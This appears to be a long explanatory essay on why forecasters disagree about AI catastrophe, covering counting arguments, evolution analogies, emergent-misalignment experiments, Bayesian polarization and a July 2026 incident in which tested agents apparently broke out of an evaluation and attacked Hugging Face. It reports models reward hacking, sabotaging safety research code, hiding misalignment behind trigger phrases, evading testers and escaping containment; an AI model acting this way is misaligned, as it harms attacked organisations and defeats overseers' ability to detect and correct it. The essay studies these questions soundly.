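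If behaviour in training can't show which of two goals a system has, people need another way to estimate the odds, and a common one is to count the possibilities. *Counting arguments in AI safety*, a post from May 2026, gives the general form: if there are many more Xs than Ys, and no strong reason to expect a Y, then an X is much more likely. For AI, the claim is that only a tiny fraction of possible goals are compatible with human survival, so a superintelligent system will probably have some other goal.

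The researchers Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope object in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn arithmetic. They describe a network trained on 992 of the 100 million possible additions of two four-digit numbers. The number of ways to answer those 992 correctly and the rest arbitrarily has about 430 million digits, and nearly all of those ways fail on new problems. Yet networks trained like this do learn to answer problems they haven't seen.

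Researchers have deliberately produced networks that score almost perfectly on their training data but no better than chance on new data. Ordinary training somehow avoids these bad networks, even though they usually lie close to the good ones it finds.

Counting possibilities works for lottery tickets because each ticket is equally likely to win. Belrose and Pope argue that nobody has justified assuming the same about an AI's possible goals. The result also depends on how one divides up the possibilities. For example, someone who lists only two, "it schemes" and "it doesn't", gets a 50% chance of scheming.

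Defenders of the argument reply that they don't need to give every goal equal weight. They can weight each goal by how readily training would produce it:

P(unintended goal | good behaviour in training) = weight of the unintended goals that fit / weight of all the goals that fit

A common choice of weight is 2^(−L), where L is the number of bits needed to specify the goal, so simpler goals count for more. Suppose one intended goal and 1,000 unintended goals fit the training behaviour. If each unintended goal takes 15 more bits to specify than the intended one, the probability of an unintended goal is 3%. If each takes only 5 more bits, the probability is 97%. Nobody knows how to measure L in a real network, so two people's estimates could easily differ by ten bits, and neither could show that the other is wrong.

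A preference for simplicity explains why networks learn to add, since the rules of addition are much simpler than a long list of arbitrary answers. But this preference may not favour the intended goal. "Go right" was apparently easier to learn than "get the coin". *Some reasons alignment doesn't generalise well* similarly argues that, in larger systems, simplicity helps intelligent behaviour carry over to new situations more than it helps good values carry over.

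In the comments on Belrose and Pope's essay, one reader thought the CoinRun result counted against the pessimists, because the agent learned the intended goal even though astronomically many strange goals would also have fit the 2% of levels that were altered. Another replied that a capable schemer is different, because every goal fits its training if behaving well for now is the best way to achieve any of them. The same commenter conceded that counting possible goals provides negligible evidence if there are other reasons to rule out scheming. The counting argument therefore depends on a separate judgment about how likely a system is to understand its situation and plan around it.

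Belrose and Pope also doubt that an AI system has a definite goal to count. They expect training to produce habits that different situations trigger, and they regard "goal" as a label that summarises the resulting behaviour. A frog snaps at both flies and small black dots, and they think there is no hidden fact about which it is really after. The CoinRun agent is weak evidence for this view, because the part that chose its actions and the part that predicted its reward had learned different proxies. But the two descriptions of the frog are interchangeable only while most small black dots are flies, and a powerful AI system will probably meet situations where the equivalent is no longer true.

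Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously is perhaps 0.1% or less. That is lower than their case seems to justify, because refuting an argument for scheming only returns people to their prior. They also give some positive reasons to expect a low probability. For example, networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when their inputs change a little, while a schemer has to change its behaviour drastically in response to a subtle sign that it could escape. This is a reasonable consideration, but it is hard to see how it supports a figure as low as 0.1%.

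### What human evolution shows

Pessimists also point to a real case in which an optimisation process produced general intelligence. Soares's *A central AI alignment problem* (2022) draws its main analogy with natural selection, which favoured people who passed on their genes. People ended up caring about food, sex and many other things instead. For most of history this made little difference to their behaviour. But when people learned about genes, they did not start eating and having sex only to spread their own, and they use condoms to have sex without reproducing.

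Pope replied in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that each person learns from scratch during their lifetime, so ancient and modern humans are more like the results of two training runs on different data than like one trained system entering a new environment. That makes it much less surprising that they would want different things.

Pope also thinks the sudden rise in human ability had a cause that doesn't apply to AI. If a brain makes two updates a second, it makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while evolution makes one. Before culture, nearly everything an animal learned died with it. Even if culture preserved only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learned, knowledge would build up about 100,000 times faster than through genes. AI developers already put most of their computing power into training one large model, so they have no comparable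 waste to eliminate. Pope compares evolution to a carmaker whose cars explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, a failure that holds no lessons for other carmakers.

The writer Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out nearly every comparison with a past case, since people can usually find some mechanism that doesn't carry over. Pope answered that he meant his clown example to show two situations that look alike but have entirely different causes. The comparison with evolution probably shows that strong selection for one thing can produce minds that care about another, but it can't show how often this happens when the people doing the selecting can look ahead.

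Christiano prefers to compare AI training with animal breeding. He thinks humans bred to be friendly and willing to accept correction would quite likely have both traits across the present range of human behaviour. If the smartest of the friendly humans ran the breeding carefully, he expects it could fail only at levels of ability far beyond those of present humans.

In a December 2025 talk, Carlsmith, who had joined Anthropic by then, added two differences between evolution and AI training. First, early humans had no concept of genetic fitness, so they could not be motivated by it, whereas a model trained on human writing already has concepts of good and bad that training can use. Second, humans evolved without any advance test of what they would do with contraceptives, but developers can put a model into new situations and see how it behaves. This works well unless the model is deceiving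 them.

### Whether abilities or values carry further

Soares thinks capabilities generalise further than alignment. Accurate thinking is useful in every subject, and many different tasks teach it. A system with false beliefs makes bad predictions and its plans fail, so training corrects the beliefs. Yudkowsky says that reality "hits back". Nothing similar corrects a system whose goal is wrong but matches the intended one on every training task.

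Soares expects a "sharp left turn", in which a system's abilities suddenly extend to many new fields without its good behaviour carrying over. For example, developers might train a system to accept being shut down and test this many times. If the system later became much better at planning, Soares expects it would be more likely to recognise that it can't achieve its goals if it is switched off, and that this would override the training.

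Pope and Beren Millidge argue the opposite. Steven Byrnes summarises their case in *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse*, a review from early 2025. People usually find it easier to know what they want than to know how to get it. Byrnes, for example, does not know how to make a super-plague, but he knows that he is against making one. If an AI system can learn preferences from people at all, it can learn preferences about things that neither it nor they can do yet. Some who hold this view add that developers can teach a model values early in training, before it can deceive anyone.

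Pope also compared eight alignment techniques with eleven recent advances in AI capability and expected none of the advances to conflict catastrophically with any of the techniques. Settings that worked for an old design might fail on a new one, for example, but he thought ordinary engineering could fix this. The advances on his list were fairly modest, though, so Soares could accept all of Pope's judgments about them and still expect trouble from a much larger jump in capability.

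Byrnes thinks the two sides have different kinds of AI in mind. The optimists picture people checking and guiding a system at nearly every step, as they did with the chatbots of the time. The pessimists picture a system that generates ideas, judges which are good and keeps building on them without help. Human science works like this, and it keeps giving people options nobody had before. Each new set of options tests whether a system's values carry over.

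Byrnes imagines a designer called Ev who built humans 100,000 years ago. He uses her to avoid arguing about evolution, which he agrees is a poor model of AI training. Ev gave humans a liking for sweet food and an urge to explore, tested them in Africa as it was then, and left. When she returns, she finds ice cream, video games and people taking drugs to suppress the appetite she gave them. The drives she installed still work, but she could hardly have predicted what people would do with them. Byrnes's point is that Ev would be surprised, even if she should be satisfied that people still have children and haven't died out. He thinks AI developers may be surprised in the same way. He is mostly pessimistic, although he grants that people can supervise AIs much more closely than Ev supervised humans.

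### One large leap or many small ones

Christiano accepts much of the pessimistic case. He doesn't think training a system to earn a reward generally makes it want that reward. He thinks a system trained to imitate a nice person would be more likely to learn to model how the examples were produced than to acquire a general habit of being nice. He also thinks humanity would have very little chance of keeping control if extremely powerful systems with the wrong goals were running somewhere.

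Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that people have to succeed on the first attempt at which failure would be fatal, but he thinks they can correct problems before then. He sees no reason why developers would train a system at a low level of intelligence and then rely on its good behaviour surviving a huge jump, because they can keep training it as its intelligence gradually rises. He also thinks they can learn from producing and studying small versions of alignment failures.

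He worries more about incentives. Companies will probably be able to build valuable products without solving the problem, so nothing will force them to solve it until it is too late. He considers Yudkowsky's reasoning about generalisation roughly right in many places but too sloppy to support an argument with several steps, and says that people mostly don't know the answers yet. Someone with this view can take the risk of catastrophe very seriously and still think near-certainty is unjustified.

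Carlsmith also suggests not giving a system new powers and new abilities at the same time. He imagines people preparing to give a dangerous job to a computer emulation of a human brain. They could get to know it well first, but they would be foolish to give it an untested intelligence-enhancing drug on the day it starts the job. An AI company could follow this rule by testing a model at a fixed level of ability before giving it new powers. The rule is harder to follow if systems become more capable while they are working, as they would in the scenario Byrnes describes.

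### The 2025 book and its critics

Yudkowsky and Soares restated the pessimistic argument in their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Carlsmith summarises it roughly as follows. Systems built with anything like present methods will end up with a tangle of strange drives that happened to produce rewarded behaviour in training. Those systems would most like a world that humans would consider worthless, and superintelligent ones will be able to bring it about. The book's website explains why a system wouldn't simply want what it was trained to want: "Because there are many ways to perform well in training." Belrose and Pope had already criticised this reasoning.

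The review *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* complains that the book offers an extended metaphor instead of clear premises and a theory that data could refute. The complaint seems partly fair, since Soares had already admitted in 2022 that people who doubted his view would probably go on doubting it until too late, because most of the advance evidence he expected was already available. But he also said what might change his mind, such as a technical understanding of intelligence or systems passing certain levels of capability without a sharp left turn. He couldn't specify those levels in advance, so his view would be hard to test in time, even though it is testable in principle.

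Carlsmith accepts that strange drives are plausible. He quotes an OpenAI model's written reasoning about whether to cheat on a task, in which garbled phrases about "illusions" kept recurring. His main objection is that strange drives need not lead to catastrophe. An image classifier can mistake a gorilla for a school bus if someone alters the picture in the right way, which no human would do, yet such classifiers often work well enough on new pictures. Someone predicting catastrophe also has to show that the strange behaviour will appear in the situations that matter, and that it will take the form of seizing power.

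Carlsmith thinks the book's argument assumes that an AI system will have unlimited power, so that any flaw in its values is fatal. Few people would trust a human with that much power either. Developers are mostly trying to build assistants that follow instructions safely, and he knows of no comparable argument that a small flaw would make such an assistant dangerous. For example, a person whose idea of honesty differs slightly from everyone else's will still refuse to tell most lies.

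In the discussion after Carlsmith's talk, someone returned to the worry about Goodhart's law, objecting that a system that searches hard enough through its options will find the rare ones where a slight flaw has terrible results. Carlsmith agreed that search was a good reason to worry. He thought a rule such as "never resist being shut down" might hold up better than a quantity the system tries to maximise, because the rule only has to reject bad actions. But he admitted that a system pursuing a long-term result might look for ways around the rule, and the rule would have to cover enough of those too.

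### What models take from human writing

Developers first train language models to predict large amounts of text, most of it written by people, and then train them to be assistants. Carlsmith suggests that this second stage may largely bring out one of the characters the model has already learned to imitate. If so, the model's behaviour in new situations may be more human than the book expects. Christiano leaned partly this way in 2022, when he gave roughly even odds that imitating human thought would be a competitive way to build the first transformative AI.

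A human-like system isn't necessarily safe. People don't generally let others shut them down or rewrite their beliefs, and Carlsmith points out that a human would find an AI system's situation very disturbing. A model that had learned ordinary human reactions might object to being treated this way. The two sides would then disagree less about whether AI is alien and more about which human traits it has learned.

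Companies often train a cheaper model on the output of a larger one, and unwanted traits can pass between them this way, according to Zershaaneh Qureshi's summary of an interview with the researcher Owain Evans. Removing the visibly bad outputs may not prevent this, because the traits can survive in subtler patterns, stay hidden until something triggers them, or appear in one model trained on the data and not in another. Two models that behave alike in tests could therefore later differ in ways that matter.

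Evans's work also offers a possible way round the underdetermination problem. He studies persona vectors, patterns inside a model that correspond to traits such as maliciousness or sycophancy (a tendency to flatter and agree). Researchers can monitor these patterns and turn them up or down. If two goals lead to the same behaviour but leave different traces inside the model, examining those traces gives evidence for one goal over the other (a likelihood ratio other than 1). So far the method gives researchers some control over a trait but does not fully explain what a model's concept of "evil", for example, contains.

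### Where the predictions differ

Carlsmith thinks that if AI systems have alien motives, the most natural expectation is that capable models will notice that they want a different world from humans and start planning to take over for that reason. As of December 2025, seven months before the Hugging Face incident, he hadn't seen this happen. Models had schemed in ways connected with reward hacking or with valuing their own survival, but not because they recognised that their ideal world was different from ours. He treated this as some evidence against the pessimistic view, and said that people should change their minds if models began to scheme for that reason.

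He also complained that some people take each alarming episode as evidence that alignment is hard but learn nothing from the many models that behave well. In 2023, for example, Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which called itself Sydney, became famous for its unsettling replies. Anyone who became more worried because of Sydney should have become somewhat less worried when later assistants didn't behave that way.

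Soares would reply that he expects good behaviour at this stage. In 2022 he predicted that models would improve on various measures of alignment before the sharp left turn, and that this would create a false sense of security. If his view and Pope's both predict well-behaved assistants, then observing such assistants gives us little reason to prefer one view over the other.

Pope, Christiano and Soares disagree about whether existing safeguards survive when a system becomes more capable. Researchers could, for example, train a model to accept shutdown, make it much more capable without repeating that training, and then give it options it never had before. Pope would expect the safeguard to mostly survive. Christiano would probably expect some failures while people can still study them. Soares would expect the safeguard to hold through modest improvements, then fail along with other safeguards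 once the system can master new fields on its own.

Researchers can run this experiment now on small increases in ability, though success there wouldn't change Soares's mind much. The most informative version needs a system that can make discoveries without help for long periods but is still weak enough for people to stop. If several such systems kept behaving as they were trained to, that would be strong evidence against his view, provided researchers could check that the systems weren't behaving well just because they knew they were being tested.

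## Why one finding worries some people and reassures others

Even a well-designed experiment may not bring forecasters together, because they can agree on what happened and still change their forecasts in opposite directions. Suppose Ann and Bob both give AI catastrophe a 10% chance, and then a test catches a model misbehaving. Ann thinks this result is twice as likely if catastrophe is coming as it would be otherwise, so her odds double from 1:9 to 2:9 and her probability rises to 18%. Bob thinks it is half as likely, because he takes it as evidence that testing works and expects a dangerous system to hide what it is doing. His odds fall to 1:18 and his probability to 5%. Both used Bayes' rule correctly, but their odds now differ by a factor of four.

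Psychologists often treat results like this as a sign of bias. Jern, Chang and Kemp (2014), in *Belief polarization is not always irrational*, worked out when they aren't. They say that two people, A and B, show contrary updating about a hypothesis H after seeing data D if

[P_A(H|D) − P_A(H)] × [P_B(H|D) − P_B(H)] < 0

For Ann and Bob, the two changes are about +0.08 and −0.05, so their product is negative. If they agreed on how likely the test was to catch something if a catastrophe was coming and if one wasn't, their estimates would have to move in the same direction, whatever their priors. For their estimates to move in opposite directions, they must disagree about something besides the catastrophe that affects the result. In one of the paper's examples, two people glance at an unfinished chess game between Smith and Jones. Both see that white is ahead, but one thinks Smith is playing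 white and the other thinks Jones is, so they draw opposite conclusions about who is the stronger player.

With AI, the disagreement might be about whether dangerous systems can hide from tests. Suppose Ann and Bob both accept these figures:

| | Chance of a catch if catastrophe is coming | Chance of a catch if it isn't |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous systems can't hide | 80% | 40% |
| Dangerous systems can hide | 20% | 40% |

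After a catch, someone certain that dangerous systems can't hide raises their estimate from 10% to 18%, while someone certain that they can hide lowers it from 10% to 5%. If Ann is only 90% sure that they can't hide, and Bob only 90% sure that they can, Ann ends at 17% and Bob at 7%. The catch reassures Bob even though he is the one who believes that AI systems can deceive their testers.

### Telling this apart from bias

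On the same figures, Bob's reading implies that a test that finds nothing should raise his estimate from 10% to 13%, while lowering Ann's to 4%. If Bob also finds a clean test reassuring, he isn't reasoning from the table. Jern and colleagues call the extreme case "inevitable belief reinforcement". Their example is a gambler who grows more convinced that a roulette wheel favours red whether the next spin comes up red, black or green, which no consistent set of probabilities allows.

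You can check your own reasoning before a result comes in. Under the standard Bayesian rules, your present probability must equal the probability you expect, on average, to hold later. The philosopher Kevin Dorst calls this the martingale property in *Polarization is Not (Standard) Bayesian*. If you can already tell that next year's AI research will leave you more worried on average, you should be more worried now. Background beliefs like those in the table can explain why two people react differently to one finding, but not why they can predict which way their own opinions will drift. In *Rational Polarization*, Dorst argues that even predictable drift can be rational, but he drops some of the standard assumptions to reach that conclusion.

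Someone with good reasons to doubt a surprising study's finding may reasonably suspect that the study is wrong, but they should keep some probability that it is right. If they discard it completely, they keep only the evidence that agrees with them and become overconfident.

Jern and colleagues tested 417 people on a medical puzzle in which two tests pointed to different diseases. By Bayes' rule, the conflicting results should have made people more certain of their first diagnosis, made them less certain or left their certainty unchanged, depending on how common each disease was. Among those who first had to say which test was more likely to be right, 43% became more certain when they should have, compared with 22% when their certainty should not have changed. People seem to respond to the structure of the problem, but many still moved the wrong way. The general theory shows that opposite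 updates can be rational, but one has to look at particular disputes to see whether they are.

### Models that know what people value

By 2023, OpenAI's GPT-4 could answer ordinary ethical questions sensibly, and it usually did what people meant rather than what they literally said. Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023) argued that people at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded and Soares runs, should therefore think alignment was easier than they had believed.

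Barnett accepted that MIRI's researchers had always expected a very capable AI to understand human values, and had always thought it would be hard to make it care about them. His claim was about a step in between, which MIRI called value identification: producing a function that a machine can use to rate how good any outcome is. Understanding alone doesn't provide that function, because a system that understands what people value might lie about it or stay silent. GPT-4 will describe what people value to anyone who asks, nearly as well as an average person could. Barnett expected developers to be able to use a later model's answers as the function.

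He had some evidence that MIRI once expected this step to be difficult. In one of Yudkowsky's parables, a genie is asked to get someone's mother out of a burning building and throws her out of it. In a 2017 talk, Soares described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional AI goes. He had written in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human would be "no easy task".

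Yudkowsky replied that since 1996 he had never thought a superintelligence would have trouble predicting what people would approve of. He had stressed the complexity of human values because developers would have to get something complicated into a system's preferences, which he had always considered harder than getting it into the system's predictions. He compared GPT-4's progress to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which would be useful if anyone could build the machine but don't solve the main problem. MIRI's 2017 research agenda supports him, since it says that a system clever enough to work out the intended goals must still somehow be built to pursue them.

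GPT-4's good answers therefore have a likelihood ratio close to 1 on whether AI will care about human values, because MIRI expected capable systems to give good answers whether or not they cared. But Rob Bensinger, also of MIRI, admitted that he and Yudkowsky had not predicted such good language ability so early, and that this had changed some of their models. In 2010, when somebody remarked that controlling Earth's destiny was "only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English", Yudkowsky answered "Well said." Barnett guesses that MIRI expected machines to understand language only when it was too late to use that ability for safety. If he is right, the early timing is probably his best argument for an update, since an AI adviser that understands human values is much more useful while people can still switch it off.

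Soares didn't think that answering ethical questions came close to solving value identification. He thought the difficulty was finding concepts that stay good when a powerful system optimises them hard, which is the dispute about Goodhart's law again. Barnett asked him to name something that people can do but models wouldn't be able to do by about 2028. Soares replied that he doubted the next generation of models, if trained only on text from before 1990, would invent proposals such as having an AI work out what people would want if they knew more and thought longer. He added that this was only a loose test of the ability he had in mind.

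Another participant in the discussion pointed out that a system with a better model of the world can represent every goal more easily, including the bad ones. Under the 2^(−L) weights used earlier for counting goals, shortening the descriptions of the intended goal and an unintended one by ten bits each does not change the odds between them.

People who fully accept Barnett's evidence can still react to it very differently. Suppose a good outcome requires developers both to specify human values and to make the system care about them, and GPT-4 raises the chance of the first from 50% to 90%. Someone who puts the chance of the second at 90% should lower their estimate of failure from 55% to 19%, while someone who puts it at 10% should lower theirs only from 95% to 91%. Soares's position is close to the latter, since he counted choosing what to aim for as less than a fifth of the problem.

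Barnett is also less alarmed than MIRI about what happens if AI systems don't come to care about human values. In another post, he expects AI systems with their own goals to seek legal rights, take jobs and trade with people rather than overthrow human institutions. So he and Yudkowsky disagree about much more than what GPT-4 showed.

A year later, Barnett stood by his argument but said he had worded it carelessly. Restating it as a point about behaviour, he said that around 2015 many people writing about AI safety expected a system to follow a flawed goal to its literal extreme, which language models mostly don't do. One reviewer thought the post had raised perhaps the most important question in the field but that the discussion had made no progress. Part of the trouble was that "human values" can mean what people say when asked, or what they would want after ideal reflection. GPT-4 is good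 evidence about what people say, but much weaker evidence about what they would want after such reflection.

### Bad code and bad character

Almost nobody had recorded a prediction about the next finding. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 6,000 coding examples in which a user asks for help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model about things unrelated to programming. On eight selected questions, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as that AI should rule over humans. The original GPT-4o never did so on those questions. The retrained model gave misaligned answers less often on a broader set of questions.

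The controls are the most informative part. Training on secure code didn't produce the effect, and neither did training on the same flawed code when the user had said it was for a computer security class. The effect apparently depended less on the code itself than on what giving it without a warning implied about the assistant. Betley and colleagues also trained a model to write insecure code only when a certain phrase appeared in the request. It gave almost no misaligned answers unless the phrase was there, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would have missed the problem.

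The worrying interpretation is that good behaviour is fragile. A developer might train a model on a narrow task for an ordinary reason and make it behave worse everywhere else, and Betley and colleagues warned that someone could do this deliberately by tampering with the training data. Yudkowsky, who is usually pessimistic about AI, gave the hopeful interpretation. He said in February 2025 that he wouldn't have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far, because it suggested that good things had become linked inside the model. If a model has something like a single setting for good and bad, training it to behave well on a few tasks could also improve its behaviour on many others.

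Before publishing, Betley's team asked other researchers to rate how surprising they would find various possible results, and they rated the real ones as highly surprising. That should make people careful with both interpretations, because predicting a strange result is much better evidence for a theory than explaining it afterward.

In November 2025, Anthropic found a similar effect in a more realistic setting. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks where cheating was possible. As the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways nobody had rewarded. When asked to work on code for a safety research project, it tried to sabotage the work 12% of the time. This connects the small harms of reward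 hacking to misbehavior closer to what concerned forecasters fear.

Standard training on chat conversations then made the model behave well in chats, but it remained misaligned in some tasks where it worked as an agent. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable worked much better. It still cheated but mostly stopped misbehaving elsewhere. As with the security class, changing what the act implied about the assistant changed what the model learned from it.

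Later work has given both sides more evidence. In *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Turner, Soligo and colleagues produced the effect by training models on bad medical, financial and sporting advice. It appeared in models as small as half a billion parameters, so it isn't limited to code or to one large model. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang and colleagues at OpenAI detected the problem from patterns inside the model much like the persona vectors that Evans studies, and they restored good behaviour with a few hundred harmless training examples.

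Optimists and pessimists both take the finding to mean that a model's traits are connected, but they disagree about whether developers' unnoticed mistakes will spread further than their deliberate corrections. The quick repairs favour the optimists, but the repaired models had already been through a great deal of training in good behaviour, so a few hundred examples may have brought back an old character rather than built a new one. The pessimists' best evidence is the model that behaved well in chats and badly elsewhere, because it would have passed ordinary checks. The findings count somewhat against the claim in Yudkowsky and Soares's book that training leaves a tangle of strange drives, because a model that turns villainous in a way people recognise at once has learned a fairly human idea of villainy. These experiments don't show whether that idea would still govern a system far more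 capable than people.

### The agents that broke into other companies

The break-in at Hugging Face took place from 11 to 13 July 2026, according to OpenAI's August technical report. Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers, disclosed it on 16 July. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents it was testing had probably carried it out. METR, a research group that measures what AI systems can do, published an independent investigation on 26 August. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests.

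Plous (1991), in *Biases in the Assimilation of Technological Breakdowns*, gave supporters and opponents of nuclear power the same description of a real breakdown that operators had safely contained. The supporters became more certain that nuclear power was safe, and the opponents more certain that it was dangerous. Jern and colleagues suggest that both reactions could be rational. Someone who thinks that breakdowns are inevitable in any plant, and that a safe plant contains them, will see a contained breakdown as evidence of safety, while someone who thinks a safe plant doesn't break down will see it as evidence of danger.

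People worried about AI catastrophe spoke out after the 2026 incidents. Insider.gr, a Greek business site relaying a Bloomberg article from mid-September, reports that the fears of "doomers" reached the general public in the two months after OpenAI's disclosure. For nearly two years before that, the doomers had seemed to be losing the argument. An Anthropic researcher resigned in September and said the leading companies were playing dice with people's lives. On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower development and outside evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman told his staff he was open to slowing down. None of them was reacting to the break-in alone, since OpenAI had also just released a much more capable model, Astra.

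The reassuring interpretation rests mainly on motive and outcome. METR concluded that the agents seemed mostly to be trying to understand how the evaluation scored them, which resembles large-scale reward hacking more than a bid for power, and nobody died. METR didn't describe the scheming for a different world that Carlsmith had said should change people's minds. The agents also don't look much like a patient schemer that behaves perfectly until it can win, because such a system would have had good reason to avoid a noisy attack on a well-known company.

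But "testing works" describes the incident poorly, because the people running the test didn't know that the agents had left it, and the victim reported the attack before OpenAI had traced it to its own systems. Bob could still take comfort that defenders outside OpenAI noticed, although that depends on how much luck was involved. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that people who see a near miss as a disaster that didn't occur underestimate the danger next time and take more risks. If good defences limited the harm, the incident is some evidence of resilience. But the agents may simply have had no use for anything more damaging, in which case it is little evidence of how defences would hold up against a system that did. Michael Deng, an analyst at Bloomberg Economics, noted that OpenAI considers Astra safer than its earlier models, but that it may also be less transparent. That would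 make the next failure harder to notice.

In late spring, just before the incidents, the Forecasting Research Institute asked how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that killed at least 10% of humanity. According to Insider.gr, the median AI expert said 5% by 2100 and the median superforecaster said 2.4%. One of the more optimistic participants thought deaths on that scale would most plausibly result from human decisions, with AI perhaps in a supporting role. Nobody at OpenAI decided to attack Hugging Face, so the incident counts a little against that view, though breaking into a company is very far from killing hundreds of millions of people. If a superforecaster at 2.4% thought the incident was twice as likely if such a catastrophe were coming than if it were not, their forecast would rise to 4.7%. If they thought it was half as likely, their forecast would fall to 1.2%.

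The roulette test applies here too. A skeptic who was reassured by the calm before July should be somewhat less reassured now. A pessimist who dismissed the calm by arguing that dangerous systems would behave well at first can't also treat the end of the calm as what the theory predicted. They may have a more detailed theory, in which clumsy failures come first and careful deception later, but then they need to say roughly when the failures should stop and what it would mean if they did.

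Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists who are sceptical of p(doom), would probably refuse to choose a likelihood ratio. In autumn 2026 they republished their 2024 essay *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* because such numbers were influencing public debate more than ever. They say the new estimates are no more rigorous than those of 2024. They argue that forecasters of human extinction have no comparable past cases to count and no tested theory to calculate from, so giving a number makes a guess look like a measurement. The same objection applies to the ratios of 2 and one half above. People can still argue about which direction the evidence points, however, and the order in which Hugging Face and OpenAI found out is relevant to that argument.

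Some people changed their views without settling on a probability. In January 2025 Gowers recorded a three-hour conversation with Yudkowsky, in which Gowers mainly argued that an AI would need wants before it could want to kill everyone. Until recently he worried more about climate change than about AI. By October 2026 he had learned more about the Hugging Face incident, read Yudkowsky and Soares's book within a day of receiving it, and begun urging others to take the risk seriously. He had agreed to advise a safety institute before most of this, so the incident alone can't explain the change. He says he is still far too uncertain to argue for a particular position.

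## Intuition, temperament and trust in peers

People who do settle on a probability of catastrophe often can't say exactly where it came from. Suppose Ann gives a 60% chance that AI far more capable than people will exist by 2100, a 40% chance that it will be misaligned if it does, and a 25% chance that people will then fail to stop it. Multiplied together, these come to 6%. But when a friend asks for her p(doom) by 2100, she says 15%. The difference is vibes, the part of a forecast that its holder can't derive from stated premises. It can be measured in odds:

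vibes = odds of the direct estimate / odds implied by the premises

The ratio is about 2.8 for Ann and about 2.4 for Kokotajlo, whose answers to Carlsmith's six premises multiplied to 44% but who put the overall risk at 65%.

The difference may not be a mistake, since Ann may be thinking of disasters that her premises leave out, such as someone using AI to design a virus. A ratio of 1 wouldn't show that she had reasoned her way to her forecast. She could get that ratio by raising her second premise to 60% and her third to 42%, perhaps without noticing that she was working backwards. Her premises also rest partly on intuition, since she probably couldn't derive the 40% from anything. The ratio therefore tends to understate how much of a forecast is intuition.

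### What an intuition may contain

Some intuition is tacit expertise. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse before she can name a symptom, because she has seen hundreds of patients and soon found out what happened to each. An engineer who has trained many models may have a similar feel for which methods will fail. That intuition deserves weight on questions about next year's models, but forecasters have no comparable experience of human extinction to learn from.

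People who know the same facts can also disagree because their general outlooks differ. Wesley, a concerned participant in the Forecasting Research Institute's 2023 study, thought the basic case for worry was easy to understand: people are trying to build something that could kill everyone if it wanted to, and they don't know how to control what it would want. Blake, a skeptic, thought the worried participants found it much easier to imagine catastrophic futures than benign ones. Rosenberg and colleagues suggest that personality, professional training and social incentives may all contribute, but they didn't measure personality, so it is unknown how much of the disagreement comes from temperament.

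Ann may also say 15% partly because people she admires say 20%. Or she may be using motivated reasoning, which means believing what suits her. Someone with shares in an AI company has a reason to hope AI is safe, and someone who has built a career in AI safety has a reason to hope the problem is important. Forecasts can also bring attention and a reputation. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, gives the example of Roger Babson, an early economic forecaster who tried to apply Newton's ideas to the economy. The method didn't work especially well, but Babson heavily advertised the forecasts that came true. These incentives push some forecasts up and others down, so knowing about them doesn't tell us which forecasts are too high.

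Intuitions can also change a lot when people think for longer. Rosenberg and colleagues asked the concerned group, whose median probability of existential catastrophe started at 25%, to imagine that by 2030 AI had killed large numbers of people in two separate events, the second worse than the first. When participants spent about ten minutes on the question, their median for this scenario was 37%. When they spent about an hour on it, the median was 17%, below the 25% they started from, perhaps because some participants now expected governments to react. Individual answers still differed widely, with one participant saying 90% and another 6%.

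### When trusted people change their minds

The study's clearest sign of deference came from questions about other people's opinions. One asked participants what they would think if, by 2030, at least three of five alignment researchers (Paul Christiano, Nate Soares, Neel Nanda, Richard Ngo and Rohin Shah) said their own probability of existential catastrophe had halved. Another asked what they would think if the median superforecaster from the 2022 tournament, who had put the probability of human extinction from AI by 2100 at 0.38%, put it at 5% or more in 2030.

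| What happens by 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptic median |
|---|---|---|
| Starting forecast | 25% | 0.1% |
| Three of the five researchers halve their estimates | 6% | 0.1% |
| The median superforecaster reaches 5% | 28% | 1% |

Each group expected to learn more from the question about people like themselves than from any other question about events before 2030. Seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said that those researchers changing their minds wouldn't change their own forecast at all. Gus, a skeptic, explained that these researchers seemed to think very differently, and that if they weren't convincing now, a change of mind wasn't clearly a reason to follow them. More than half of each group said they were satisfied with the other group, so simple hostility doesn't explain this.

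Expecting to change one's mind when trusted peers do may be quite reasonable, though it looks like herd behaviour. If three careful researchers became much less worried, they would probably have a reason, such as the discovery of a reliable way to check a model's goals. A participant in 2023 couldn't know what the discovery would be, but could expect to find it convincing too. The participant would be treating the researchers' change of mind as a sign of new evidence. Rosenberg and colleagues think this explanation is more likely than conformity, though they couldn't separate the two.

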